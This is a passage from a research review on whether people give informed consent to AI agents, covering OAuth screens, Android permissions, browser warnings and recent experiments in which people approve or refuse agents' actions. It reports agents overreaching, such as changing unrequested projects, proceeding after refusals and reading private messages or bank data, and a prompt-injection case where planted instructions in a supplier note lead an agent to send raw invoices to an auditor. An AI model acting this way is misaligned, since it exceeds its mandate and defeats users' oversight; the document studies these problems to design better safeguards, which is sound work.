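| Work cloud storage | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
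| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |

Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who used AI more were more willing to share. Each person's choices were fairly consistent within a subject area, though less so where the stakes were higher. About 85 per cent of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart-home requests, compared with between 32 and 44 per cent for shopping, finance and travel.

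No participant handled every request correctly, judged by what the researchers had determined each task required, and 97 per cent shared something unnecessary at least once. When the agent presented unneeded data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data 78.2 per cent of the time. When they had worked out for themselves that the data was unnecessary, they refused 62.5 per cent of the time. So people who understand a task can use that knowledge to decide what to share, but many accept the agent's account of what it needs.

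The prediction model combines a language model, which uses a person's past decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy, with a second system that uses the choices of people who have answered similarly. It predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Always granting access would have been correct 69 per cent of the time, because people allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. Without a history of the person's decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than always granting access. The model wrongly granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused, or roughly 350 requests. Its most confident predictions, which covered about a quarter of requests, were 94.4 per cent accurate.

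On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a correct prediction can't count as consent, because authorising is something a person does, and here Ruth has done nothing. A close parallel in medicine is substituted judgement, where a relative decides as an unconscious patient would have decided. That can be a good way to respect the patient's values, but nobody describes the patient as having consented. Doctors resort to it because they can't ask the patient, whereas Ruth can be asked.

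She could, however, authorise the predictor itself under a standing rule to "decide as I would". Her consent to that rule could be informed if she knew which requests it covered and how often it went wrong, and could review its decisions. The assistant would then be acting on her consent to the rule, much as Marcus acts on what he reasonably believes she wants. The analogy is loose, because Marcus's belief is based on what Ruth has told him, while the model's prediction is based partly on what strangers chose.

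The accuracy figure also covers only "always" and "never" answers, from the 181 people who gave them often enough. For work email, the most common answer was to share but ask next time. A model that decides without asking goes against that answer, even if it guesses the decision correctly. The model also learns from what people clicked, so it will reproduce their mistakes. If Ruth has been sharing too much because her assistant said it needed the data, a perfect predictor would go on sharing too much, without considering what her clients expect. Wu and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and accept that users may have to stay involved where its confidence is low.

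### Software professionals as a comparison

Lack of training may not be the only cause of these problems. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied highly trained people. They interviewed, between June and August 2026, 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, mostly for coding, and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

In the survey, 73.0 per cent of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6 per cent doubted that agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take. The interviews suggest an explanation. Practitioners felt sure of what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs, but much less sure of how the agent chose its steps or where data went. Almost half the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and one said, "I only understand the output".

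Just under half of respondents (47.7 per cent) said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. They warn designers of adaptive systems not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. A model trained on past clicks can mistake such approvals for preferences.

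Several interviewees had also seen agents overreach. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests in a row, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

These findings support only limited conclusions about Ruth. If professional software developers can't tell what an agent does out of sight, a more technical consent screen is unlikely to help her find out. She also has fewer ways to check. In the survey, 73.9 per cent of practitioners reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0 per cent looked at its reasoning or logs, and some interviewees relied on isolated test environments or backups. Ruth can't undo a sent email the way a developer can restore an earlier version of a file.

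Lay users may understand some things better than practitioners do. Ruth can judge a draft reply to the Okafors better than most programmers could, because knowing what to tell a buyer is her job. But she might well be less doubtful than the practitioners about hidden activity, since that doubt takes some idea of what could be hidden.

Two of the survey's results would mislead if applied directly to someone like Ruth. Almost 59 per cent of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A coding agent seldom needs anyone's mail, so a programmer loses little by refusing, and the result shouldn't be read as expert advice against what Ruth is doing. The survey also found that 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense when the main fear is a damaged file, but for someone holding a seller's lowest price in confidence,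 letting an agent read it can itself be harmful.

### AI use among real estate agents and contractors

It is hard to say how many people are in Ruth's position, because the surveys of her occupation measure AI use. The National Association of REALTORS's *2026 REALTORS® Technology Report* (2026) found that 23 per cent of its members use AI daily. *AI, New Tech Resetting the Client Experience for the Better* (Catarevas, 2026) reports that another 25 per cent use it weekly, and 12 per cent don't use it and have no plans to. It compares that 12 per cent with the 32 per cent who had not tried AI in 2025, but the figures aren't equivalent, because a member who had not tried AI but meant to would count only towards the 2025 figure.

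*These 2 types of Realtors are emerging in the AI era* (Pipitone, 2026) cites surveys that put AI use among real estate agents higher, at 82 per cent. The association's own results varied with the question. In its *2025 REALTORS® Technology Survey* (Marroquin, 2025), 69 per cent of respondents reported using AI at least a few times a month, but only 41 per cent of the same sample picked it from a list of emerging technologies they currently used. The survey received 1,241 usable responses from 49,233 invited members, or 2.5 per cent. The stated margin of error of 2.78 points does not account for possible differences between members who answer technology surveys and those who ignore them.

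People can use AI without connecting it to an account. The most common uses among members who use AI in 2026 were writing listing descriptions (75 per cent), social media posts (56 per cent) and emails and follow-ups (52 per cent). Ruth could do all of that by pasting text into a chat window, with no OAuth grant. Fewer than 10 per cent used AI to automate client updates, which is closer to what an agent does. In 2025, 21 per cent used a customer database with AI features, the item nearest to a connected account. Marroquin reports no question about connecting AI to email or calendars, or about the permissions involved, and the published findings for 2026 contain none either.

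In the 2025 survey, brokers supplied transaction software to 39 per cent of respondents, while 48 per cent had bought their own cloud storage. When respondents choose and pay for a service themselves, there may be nobody else to check what they connect to it.

Figures for building contractors are harder to establish. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS, 2026), draws on more than 3,100 responses, but they come from surveyors and other professionals, so they are a poor guide to a four-person remodelling firm. The report also observes that software makers have added AI features to programs surveyors already use every day, which probably applies to contractors' software too. A contractor whose job-management software gains an assistant in an update might never see a new consent screen, because the software already holds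 the client records.

### Confidence and comprehension

Self-report is good evidence of what people remember, believe and say they want. Balash and colleagues learned more from it than most researchers because they could check memory against a record, which showed that 52 people had forgotten a grant. Without such a record, the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When offered a list of considerations, 83 per cent of participants with apps agreed that they thought about security before granting access. When asked in an open question what they had considered, some said nothing, and one explained, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

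People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true rates of forgetting and default approval are probably higher than the reported ones. The samples could bias the results in either direction. Prolific participants in the 2021 study were younger than the general population and presumably at ease online. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through Reddit and LinkedIn, where people with strong feelings about agents are easier to find. Wu's participants decided on requests from an imaginary assistant, with no client waiting for a reply. Experiments that measure attention to real dialogs avoid some of these problems.

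In the 2021 study, 31 per cent of people with apps had at least one permission they were not confident they understood. The study did not test whether people who were confident had understood correctly.

To find out, a study would need to show working real estate agents and contractors a real consent screen and ask which of their clients' documents the assistant could open. Neither the three academic studies nor the published results of the Realtor surveys include such a test.

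## Experiments on permission dialogs before AI agents

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) came close to running that test on phone apps in 2011. It is one of several experiments, published between 2010 and 2023, on install screens, licence dialogs, browser warnings and login pages. None involved an AI agent, so they are only background to Ruth's case. But they shaped the expectations that people now bring to agents, chiefly that users click through anything that interrupts their task, although the evidence for that is more mixed than people tend to assume.

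### Android's install screens

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the phone's owner could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 owners recruited through in-app advertisements and watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security, so that participants wouldn't pay closer attention than usual.

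In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. The rate was similar among the 24 people observed, four of whom looked. Ten others knew the page listed permissions but didn't look, and the remaining ten didn't know it listed them.

The survey showed each person three permissions as Android displayed them and asked what each one let an app do. Only eight of 302 people (2.6 per cent) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53 per cent of answers contained at least one correct option. So people often understood part of what a permission allowed but were wrong about its limits. In one version of the question about "Read SMS or MMS", 38.5 per cent thought the permission also covered email.

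Participants had trouble telling what an app couldn't do, even when the app was familiar. Nine of the 25 observed participants correctly answered whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. To know what an app can't do, a person has to know which permissions it lacks, and Android had 134 of them. One participant with some experience writing Android apps answered incorrectly for this reason. Ruth has the same problem with "View your email messages and settings". She can be sure that it excludes sending only if she knows that Google has a separate scope for sending email.

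Refusals weren't good evidence of understanding either. In the survey, 57 per cent claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in person, five of 25 people could give any, and two of those five were very poor at explaining what permissions meant.

Felt, Ha and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks rather than resources. They also advised against letting people grant permissions one at a time until comprehension improved. Google later did the opposite with its item-by-item consent screen. Low comprehension weakens the case for finer choices, but someone who recognises a single alarming item can refuse it without giving up the whole app.

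Their paper also describes a study of Facebook, whose dialog for outside apps is closer to OAuth. King and colleagues asked people using a survey app on Facebook whether they had noticed the permission dialog when they opened it, and only a minority had. The participants knew that a privacy researcher had made the app, which probably made them less cautious. On each of several basic questions, such as whether Facebook itself makes the apps on its platform, about half answered correctly. Balash and colleagues later found some of the same misplaced trust among Google users.

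### Habit and wording

Three of the ten people who knew about Android's permissions but didn't look at them said they used to. This is habituation, the loss of attention to a warning or prompt after seeing it many times. Around nine in ten Android apps displayed permission warnings, so people saw them often.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010) studied a related habit in *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They varied three features of a consent dialog to make twelve versions, and used response times and whether people opened the online help to separate considered answers from automatic ones. Polite wording and button labels that stressed the user's freedom to choose made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology suggests that polite requests win more agreement. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the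 more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had learned from years of compulsory licence dialogs to accept anything that looked like one.

These people had sought out a privacy tool, so they presumably cared more than most about what they agreed to. The result matters for OAuth because Google's consent screens share a layout, which helps Ruth recognise a genuine one, but she may also learn where the Allow button is. Unfamiliar wording might slow her down, although a drop in consent doesn't show that those who still agreed had a better understanding of what they were agreeing to.

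### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found much better behaviour. It used data on 25.4 million Chrome and Firefox security warnings, most of them shown in May and June 2013, to count how often people clicked through to the page they wanted.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
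| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't confirm that the connection is secure) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found higher click-through rates, of 55 to 80 per cent, for SSL warnings much like Firefox's. In one of those studies, more than 40 per cent of participants said that the laboratory itself had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Any experiment in which people approve actions on an account that isn't theirs may have the same problem.

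Akhawe and Felt list several causes besides design for the 37-point gap between the browsers' SSL warnings. Chrome didn't let people bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure leaves out cases where users would probably have been most careful. That alone could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that a follow-up experiment displayed a copy of Firefox's warning inside Chrome and found that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

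The browser data also contain signs of habituation. The most common SSL error in Chrome accounted for 56 per cent of SSL warnings. People clicked through it 82 per cent of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18 per cent of warnings, and people clicked through those 57 per cent of the time, taking about a second longer. Habituation could explain the difference, but regular visitors to a site may also have learned to expect the more common error. People rarely sought more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6 per cent of Chrome's SSL warnings.

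Eye tracking can show where people looked, which click counts can't. Akhawe and Felt cite an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in which none of 16 participants, asked to browse normally, looked at the lock icon that marks a secure connection. The study is good evidence that people overlook small symbols, but it provides little evidence about habituation, which researchers can observe only by following the same person through repeated exposures.

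### Safer choices without better understanding

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a randomised experiment that Felt, Ainslie and colleagues ran on Chrome's SSL warning in the summer of 2014, with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition. Under the old warning, people stayed away from the site 30.9 per cent of the time. Rewriting the text in plain language raised the figure only to 32.1 per cent. When the researchers also changed the layout, making the safe choice a bright blue button and moving the link to continue behind the word "Advanced", it rose to 58.3 per cent. After Google released the new design to everyone, the rate rose from 37 to 62 per cent and was still 61 per cent several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the change.

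The new text did little to improve comprehension. In short surveys that collected 7,537 answers in total, the researchers asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malware or having a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2 per cent chose correctly, up from 37.7 per cent with the old text, but guessing between the two options would have given about 50 per cent. Most people also thought more data was at risk than actually was. The researchers wrote that they "failed at our goal of a well-understood warning".

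Felt, Ainslie and colleagues nearly doubled the rate of safe choices, though most people could not have said what they were avoiding. This is awkward for informed consent, because it means a dialog's design can change what people choose without improving their understanding. A company that wanted more approvals could presumably use the same technique by making Allow the blue button.

The technique is easier to defend for browser warnings because the browser's makers usually know what the user should do. Google's list of malware and phishing sites has so few errors that almost everyone who sees a warning should turn back. The company that makes Ruth's assistant doesn't know whether she should send a particular message to the Okafors. The design can show her the message clearly, but there is no safe option to steer her towards, because wrongly refusing a reply could lose a buyer.

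### Permissions at the point of login

The experiment closest to an OAuth decision is by Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023), in *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*. They showed 200 people in the US and Canada the login page of one of four websites and asked whether they would sign in with Google, Facebook, Apple, or an email address and password. The participants then saw which permissions the site would request under each of the three outside accounts, and chose again.

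After seeing the permissions, 56 people (28 per cent) changed their choice, and 48 of them moved to an option that shared less data. The shift was statistically significant at two of the four sites, the *New York Times* and the shopping site Rakuten. Rakuten is the most relevant to Ruth, because its Google login requested access to the user's email messages. Of the 50 people who saw that site, 25 chose Google at first and ten did after seeing the permissions. At Airbnb and the Canadian broadcaster CBC, many had already chosen an option that revealed little, or considered the requested data acceptable.

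Participants made hypothetical choices from screenshots. Asking them to choose again right after showing them privacy information also hints that they should reconsider, and no comparison group chose twice without seeing it. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than measured, although politeness alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 25 to ten.

Unlike Ruth, the participants could also refuse the email permission and still use Rakuten by pressing a different button, and they could see the alternatives side by side. Real login pages don't offer that comparison. *Empirical Analysis and Privacy Implications in OAuth-based Single Sign-On Systems* (Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2021), an earlier survey of the 500 most popular sites in each of five countries, found that sites often request more data through one login option than another. A user would have to start logging in with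 each option to discover this. The options that protected privacy best also tended to come last on the page.

### From install time to runtime

Android's designers put permissions on the install page partly because they feared frequent prompts would teach people to press OK. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how apps used the permissions granted at install. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week, and the phones logged apps using permissions 27 million times. About three quarters of these uses happened when the person had no visible sign that the app was running, often with the screen off.

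At the end of the week, the researchers reminded participants of moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, such as location or text messages, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Under Android's rules at the time, participants had formally agreed to all of these uses by installing the apps. At least 80 per cent would have blocked at least one request, and participants wanted to block over a third of the requests overall. Their answers depended on how much they worried about that kind of data and whether they could see why the app needed it.

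Asking users every time would not have worked, because apps checked the most sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for the average participant. Android 6.0 adopted a compromise called runtime permission. An app asks for a permission, such as microphone access, when it first needs it, and the user can refuse that request and still keep the app.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people through six weeks of Android permission prompts and questioned them immediately after their decisions. They approved 84 per cent of requests. Many considered whether the app needed the permission for what they were doing, which suggests they were not just clicking through. Refusals ranged from 10 per cent for the calendar to 23 per cent for the microphone, and a common reason for refusing was that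 people could change the setting later. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) also found that context mattered. Its 1,719 participants, in ten countries and regions, were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected.

It is harder to say how much runtime prompts improved on the install page, because Bonné and colleagues did not compare the two. Immediately after approving a request, people were comfortable with 90 per cent of their approvals. In a survey at the end of the six weeks, they were not at all comfortable with 29 per cent of the access they were asked about. People may have changed their minds, but the final survey also covered some older grants and described the data instead of naming the permission. For instance, it asked how people would feel about an app "knowing who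 is calling you". Part of the discomfort may have come from reading for the first time what the permission meant.

Android's runtime permission prompts appear only at the first use, when the reason is usually obvious, and later uses happen without the person being asked again. In a later study described by Bonné and colleagues, Wijesekera's group predicted when a new situation would change a person's answer and asked again only then. Among 131 participants, this matched people's preferences much better than asking once. Wu and colleagues' permission predictor for AI agents builds on the same idea. An "Always allow" button on an agent's permission prompt creates the same problem as Android's prompts, because Ruth's answer about the first message would apply to every later one.

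### The conditions that separate the results

How often people see prompts explains much of the disagreement. Most Chrome users saw an SSL warning once a month or less, and the redesigned warning remained effective. Participants in the study by Bonné and colleagues reported on over a thousand permission decisions, at least six each in six weeks. At 960 prompts a year, Ruth would answer about 110 in the same period. If five of the 960 should be refused, she will have learned from the other 955 that Allow is the right answer.

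Specific dialogs did better than general ones. Android's install page listed resources such as "Full Internet access" and left people to work out the consequences, whereas a runtime request for the microphone appeared when someone tried to record something. What people lost by refusing varied just as widely. Leaving a suspicious page meant losing that one page, and choosing another login meant losing almost nothing, but cancelling an installation meant going without the app.

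Ruth's OAuth consent screen resembles the Android install page in all of these respects except frequency. It appears before she has used the assistant, it describes operations in general terms, and if she refuses access to her mail, she can't use the assistant to schedule showings. The old experiments give little reason to expect that she will read the screen closely, or understand its limits if she does.

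How users will respond to permission prompts is harder to predict. A card asking about one draft to the Okafors has most of the features that made the better dialogs work, but it appears far more often than any of them did. Each draft is different, which might hold the user's attention for longer than an identical warning would. But the card and its buttons stay the same, and the users in Böhme and Köpsell's experiment responded to how a dialog looked.

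When the assistant is allowed to read mail without asking, Ruth is in much the same position as the participants in Wijesekera's phone study. They objected to a third of what their apps had done, but found out only when a researcher showed them.

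## Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions

Since late 2025, several experiments have recorded what people do when an AI agent asks for permission. The closest to Ruth's situation is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 US adults, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The session, including questionnaires before and after, took about eleven minutes on average.

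### Seven requests nobody made

The assistant followed a fixed script of 18 actions while sorting the person's inbox and calendar, helping them get to the airport and finishing their trip plans. Eleven of the actions served those tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the person's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group of 34 people answered a prompt for each of the assistant's 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, and the assistant took eight without asking and asked about the other ten. The 35 people in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the actions fell outside those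 categories and ran without a prompt. All three groups saw the same plain description of each action they were asked about.

The table gives the share of prompts about overreach that people approved.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Model review | Own standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
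| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules approved the most overreach in every row. The last column exaggerates the difference from the other two designs, though, because it leaves out anyone whose rule had already settled the question. Ten of the 35 had banned access to private information, so they never saw the two prompts about it, and those who did see them were presumably less cautious. A fairer comparison counts all 245 overreach actions in that group, with or without a prompt. Of these, 148 (60.4 per cent) went ahead, still well above the 40.3 and 46.1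 per cent for the other two designs.

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than a prompt for every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. These late recruits didn't create the gap from the first group, which was larger, at 25.0 points, in the initial random sample. But that sample had only 16 people in the standing-rules group, against 34 and 44 in the others. If the split was meant to be even, about 31 would be expected, so people asked to write rules may have given up more often. Those who stayed may have been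 unusually willing to go along with the assistant.

### Whether an approved purchase is still overreach

Yan labels an action as overreach whether or not the person would have welcomed it. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and clicks Allow knows what the assistant will do and what it will cost, and could refuse without losing anything else. That is close to what Faden and Beauchamp mean by autonomous authorisation. Clicking Allow adds insurance to the task, so it would be odd to call the purchase a failure of consent.

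Several details support this reading. People in the first group approved 94.1 per cent of the actions their tasks required and 40.3 per cent of the rest, so they were telling the two apart. Their approval rate ranged from about one in five for the public post to nearly nine in ten for the call to the airport, which most people probably saw as harmless. (Without that call, the approval rates for the three groups are 32.4, 39.8 and 60.7 per cent.) The first group took about eight seconds per prompt on average, and the standing-rules group about nine. A few slow people could have raised those averages, but eight seconds is enough to read one line. By comparison, half the clicks through Chrome's most common security warning came within 1.7 seconds.

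Researchers' labels can also be stricter than ordinary judgement. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged 106 actions that an agent might take in office tasks, without seeing how the test had classified them. A majority considered six of the 58 "unauthorised" actions to be authorised, and none of the 48 permitted actions to be unauthorised. If Yan's labels are too strict to a similar degree, perhaps one in ten of the overreach actions was something people would have considered part of the job.

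Other results are harder to explain as free and informed choices. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants in general terms about similar actions, including whether an assistant should read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The standing-rules group later saw 56 prompts for overreach that matched something they had said an assistant should never do, and approved 24 of them. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one.

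They may have changed their minds, since a specific request in the middle of a trip can look more reasonable than a hypothetical one. But the wording also differed. In the earlier question, people were told that nobody had asked for the action. The prompt read "Read your private messages", with no label to show whether the task needed this, so some people may have assumed that it did. That would be a failure of disclosure, and reading more carefully might not have prevented the mistake.

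At the end of Yan's experiment, each participant saw the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These answers could help distinguish between the explanations above. An approved purchase marked "Fine with it" was probably a real choice, while one marked "Not what I wanted" would suggest inattention or misunderstanding. The paper does not report the answers.

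Participants also had nothing at stake, since nobody was charged for the lounge pass and the private messages were not real. People would probably approve fewer actions if their own money and mail were at risk, so the approval rates are less reliable than the differences between groups, which all worked under the same conditions.

For Ruth, the insurance example is reassuring only about things that are hers to decide, which a seller's confidential correspondence is not.

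### Rules that leave the decision for later

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, and sixteen of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. They set ten of the other rules to "allow" and sixteen to "never". As a result, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" was a sensible choice. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the $35 airport ride people needed. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing they needed. Even so, 23 people chose "ask" for that category and ten chose "never". They could not have known in advance what would come up that day, and Yan describes the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

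The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time because people spent time writing them. Total time averaged 129 seconds with the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action.

In the model-review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, and the instructions had explained that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. People still approved 46.1 per cent of these actions. Better detection would not have changed that figure, though a clearer statement of why the assistant was asking might have.

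It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more often when asked. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or treated a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Yan's three designs differ in too many ways to test either idea.

### What the next step leaves out

All seven overreach actions in Yan's study were visible in the prompt. An agent can also propose a step that looks harmless but is a problem because of something the agent did earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

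The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, sending is part of the job, and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful person could read the whole prompt and approve it. To see the problem, she would have to connect the file with how the agent made it and with her original instruction. Ruth could face the same situation if she told her assistant to send the Okafors' lender only the sale price, and it built the attachment from the whole closing file.

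Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one version and made twelve decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all.

The conventional prompt briefly described the next action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step in time order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but quoted the original instruction at the top, highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, that statement began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The prompt left the user to decide whether this broke her instruction.

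| Measure | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. With the ledger, they approved about a quarter, and their comprehension improved. The improvement in comprehension is the more encouraging result for informed consent, because people can make safer choices without understanding the risk. Google's redesigned browser warning nearly doubled safe choices, but most people still misunderstood the risk.

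Most of the benefit came from giving people the facts, since moving from the conventional prompt to the full log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 points. Moving from the log to the ledger changes only how the facts are arranged, and the evidence that this helps is weak. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have made no difference. People were somewhat quicker with the ledger than with the log. The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either version.

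Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Suppose again that Ruth answers 960 prompts a year and should refuse five. At the experiment's rates, she would approve about 2.8 of those five with the conventional prompt and 1.2 with the ledger. She would also wrongly refuse about 80 of the 955 legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 135 with the ledger. The ledger would therefore prevent one or two more bad actions a year, but it would add about 55 wrong refusals and four and a half hours of reading. That could be worthwhile if one of those actions would have exposed a client's finances. But someone who almost never sees an unsafe request would probably become less suspicious, which would reduce both the benefit and the drawbacks.

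The ledger also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test without participants, that software detected 107 of 120 violations. A user would get no warning sentence about the other 13, and might trust the prompt more because such sentences usually appear. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice when the summary is wrong. Whether the agent or separate software should write such explanations is another question.

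### Naming the consequence

Yan's rules and the ledger describe an action by its consequence, such as spending money or sending raw invoices to an outsider, while OAuth scopes describe operations. To measure how much these descriptions differ, Yan had three people label 120 agent tools by consequence, using each tool's name, description and required inputs. Yan then tested whether automatic methods could reproduce the labels.

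One method imitated OAuth by classifying each tool as read, write or admin access and inferring its consequences from that level. The results matched the human labels exactly for 16.7 per cent of tools, compared with 43.3 per cent for keyword matching and 72.5 per cent for a language model that read each tool's full description. The OAuth-style method does badly because its levels are broad: "write" covers saving a note, paying a bill and deleting a file. When only the main consequence had to be right, the OAuth-style method reached 75.8 per cent and the language model 90.0 per cent.

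The 16.7 per cent figure suggests why a person who has understood a scope may still be unable to say what the software could do to her. It does not measure Google's consent screen, whose scopes are finer than three levels and whose descriptions mention sending and deleting. The language model does not fully solve the problem either. When Yan simulated "never" rules based on its labels, the rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked.

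Prompts, like scopes, can name an action without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that 31 involved prompts that displayed a command without its effect. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever the script contains. Ruth is unlikely to see that command, but she would be just as unable to tell what "Run update_contact on record 4471" would change.

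### When to ask, and how far an answer should reach

Better wording helps only if the agent asks at a useful moment. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing as a trade-off. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but checking only at the end means that an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Errors accumulate, so an agent that gets each step of an eight-step shopping task right with probability 0.875 gets all eight right with probability 0.875⁸, or about 0.34.

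For each possible point for the next check, their model adds the time the user needs to confirm the work so far to the expected time for finding the first error and redoing the steps that followed. It then works backwards from the end of the task to choose the set of checks with the lowest total time. In an experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Nearly all the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29 per cent less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made tasks slightly slower.

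This favours asking Ruth early, for example when the assistant has chosen which thread to work from and before it writes to anyone. But Zhou and colleagues measured mistakes in carrying out a task, not overreach, and their model counts only the time lost. Time doesn't capture the harm of sending an inspection report to the wrong buyer, which can't be undone the way a mistake in a shopping cart can. A schedule based on time alone could skip the check before an irreversible step if the agent usually gets that step right. The researchers suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

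Another way to reduce prompts is to reuse a user's earlier answer within limits. A user who clicks the usual "Always allow" button to let an agent email one brochure also lets it email anything to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as always allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient.

ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does to it. A later action runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approved limits on all four. If Ruth let her assistant send listing brochures to the Okafors, it could send them another brochure without asking. It would have to ask again before sending the brochure to someone else or sending the Okafors a file from a seller's folder.

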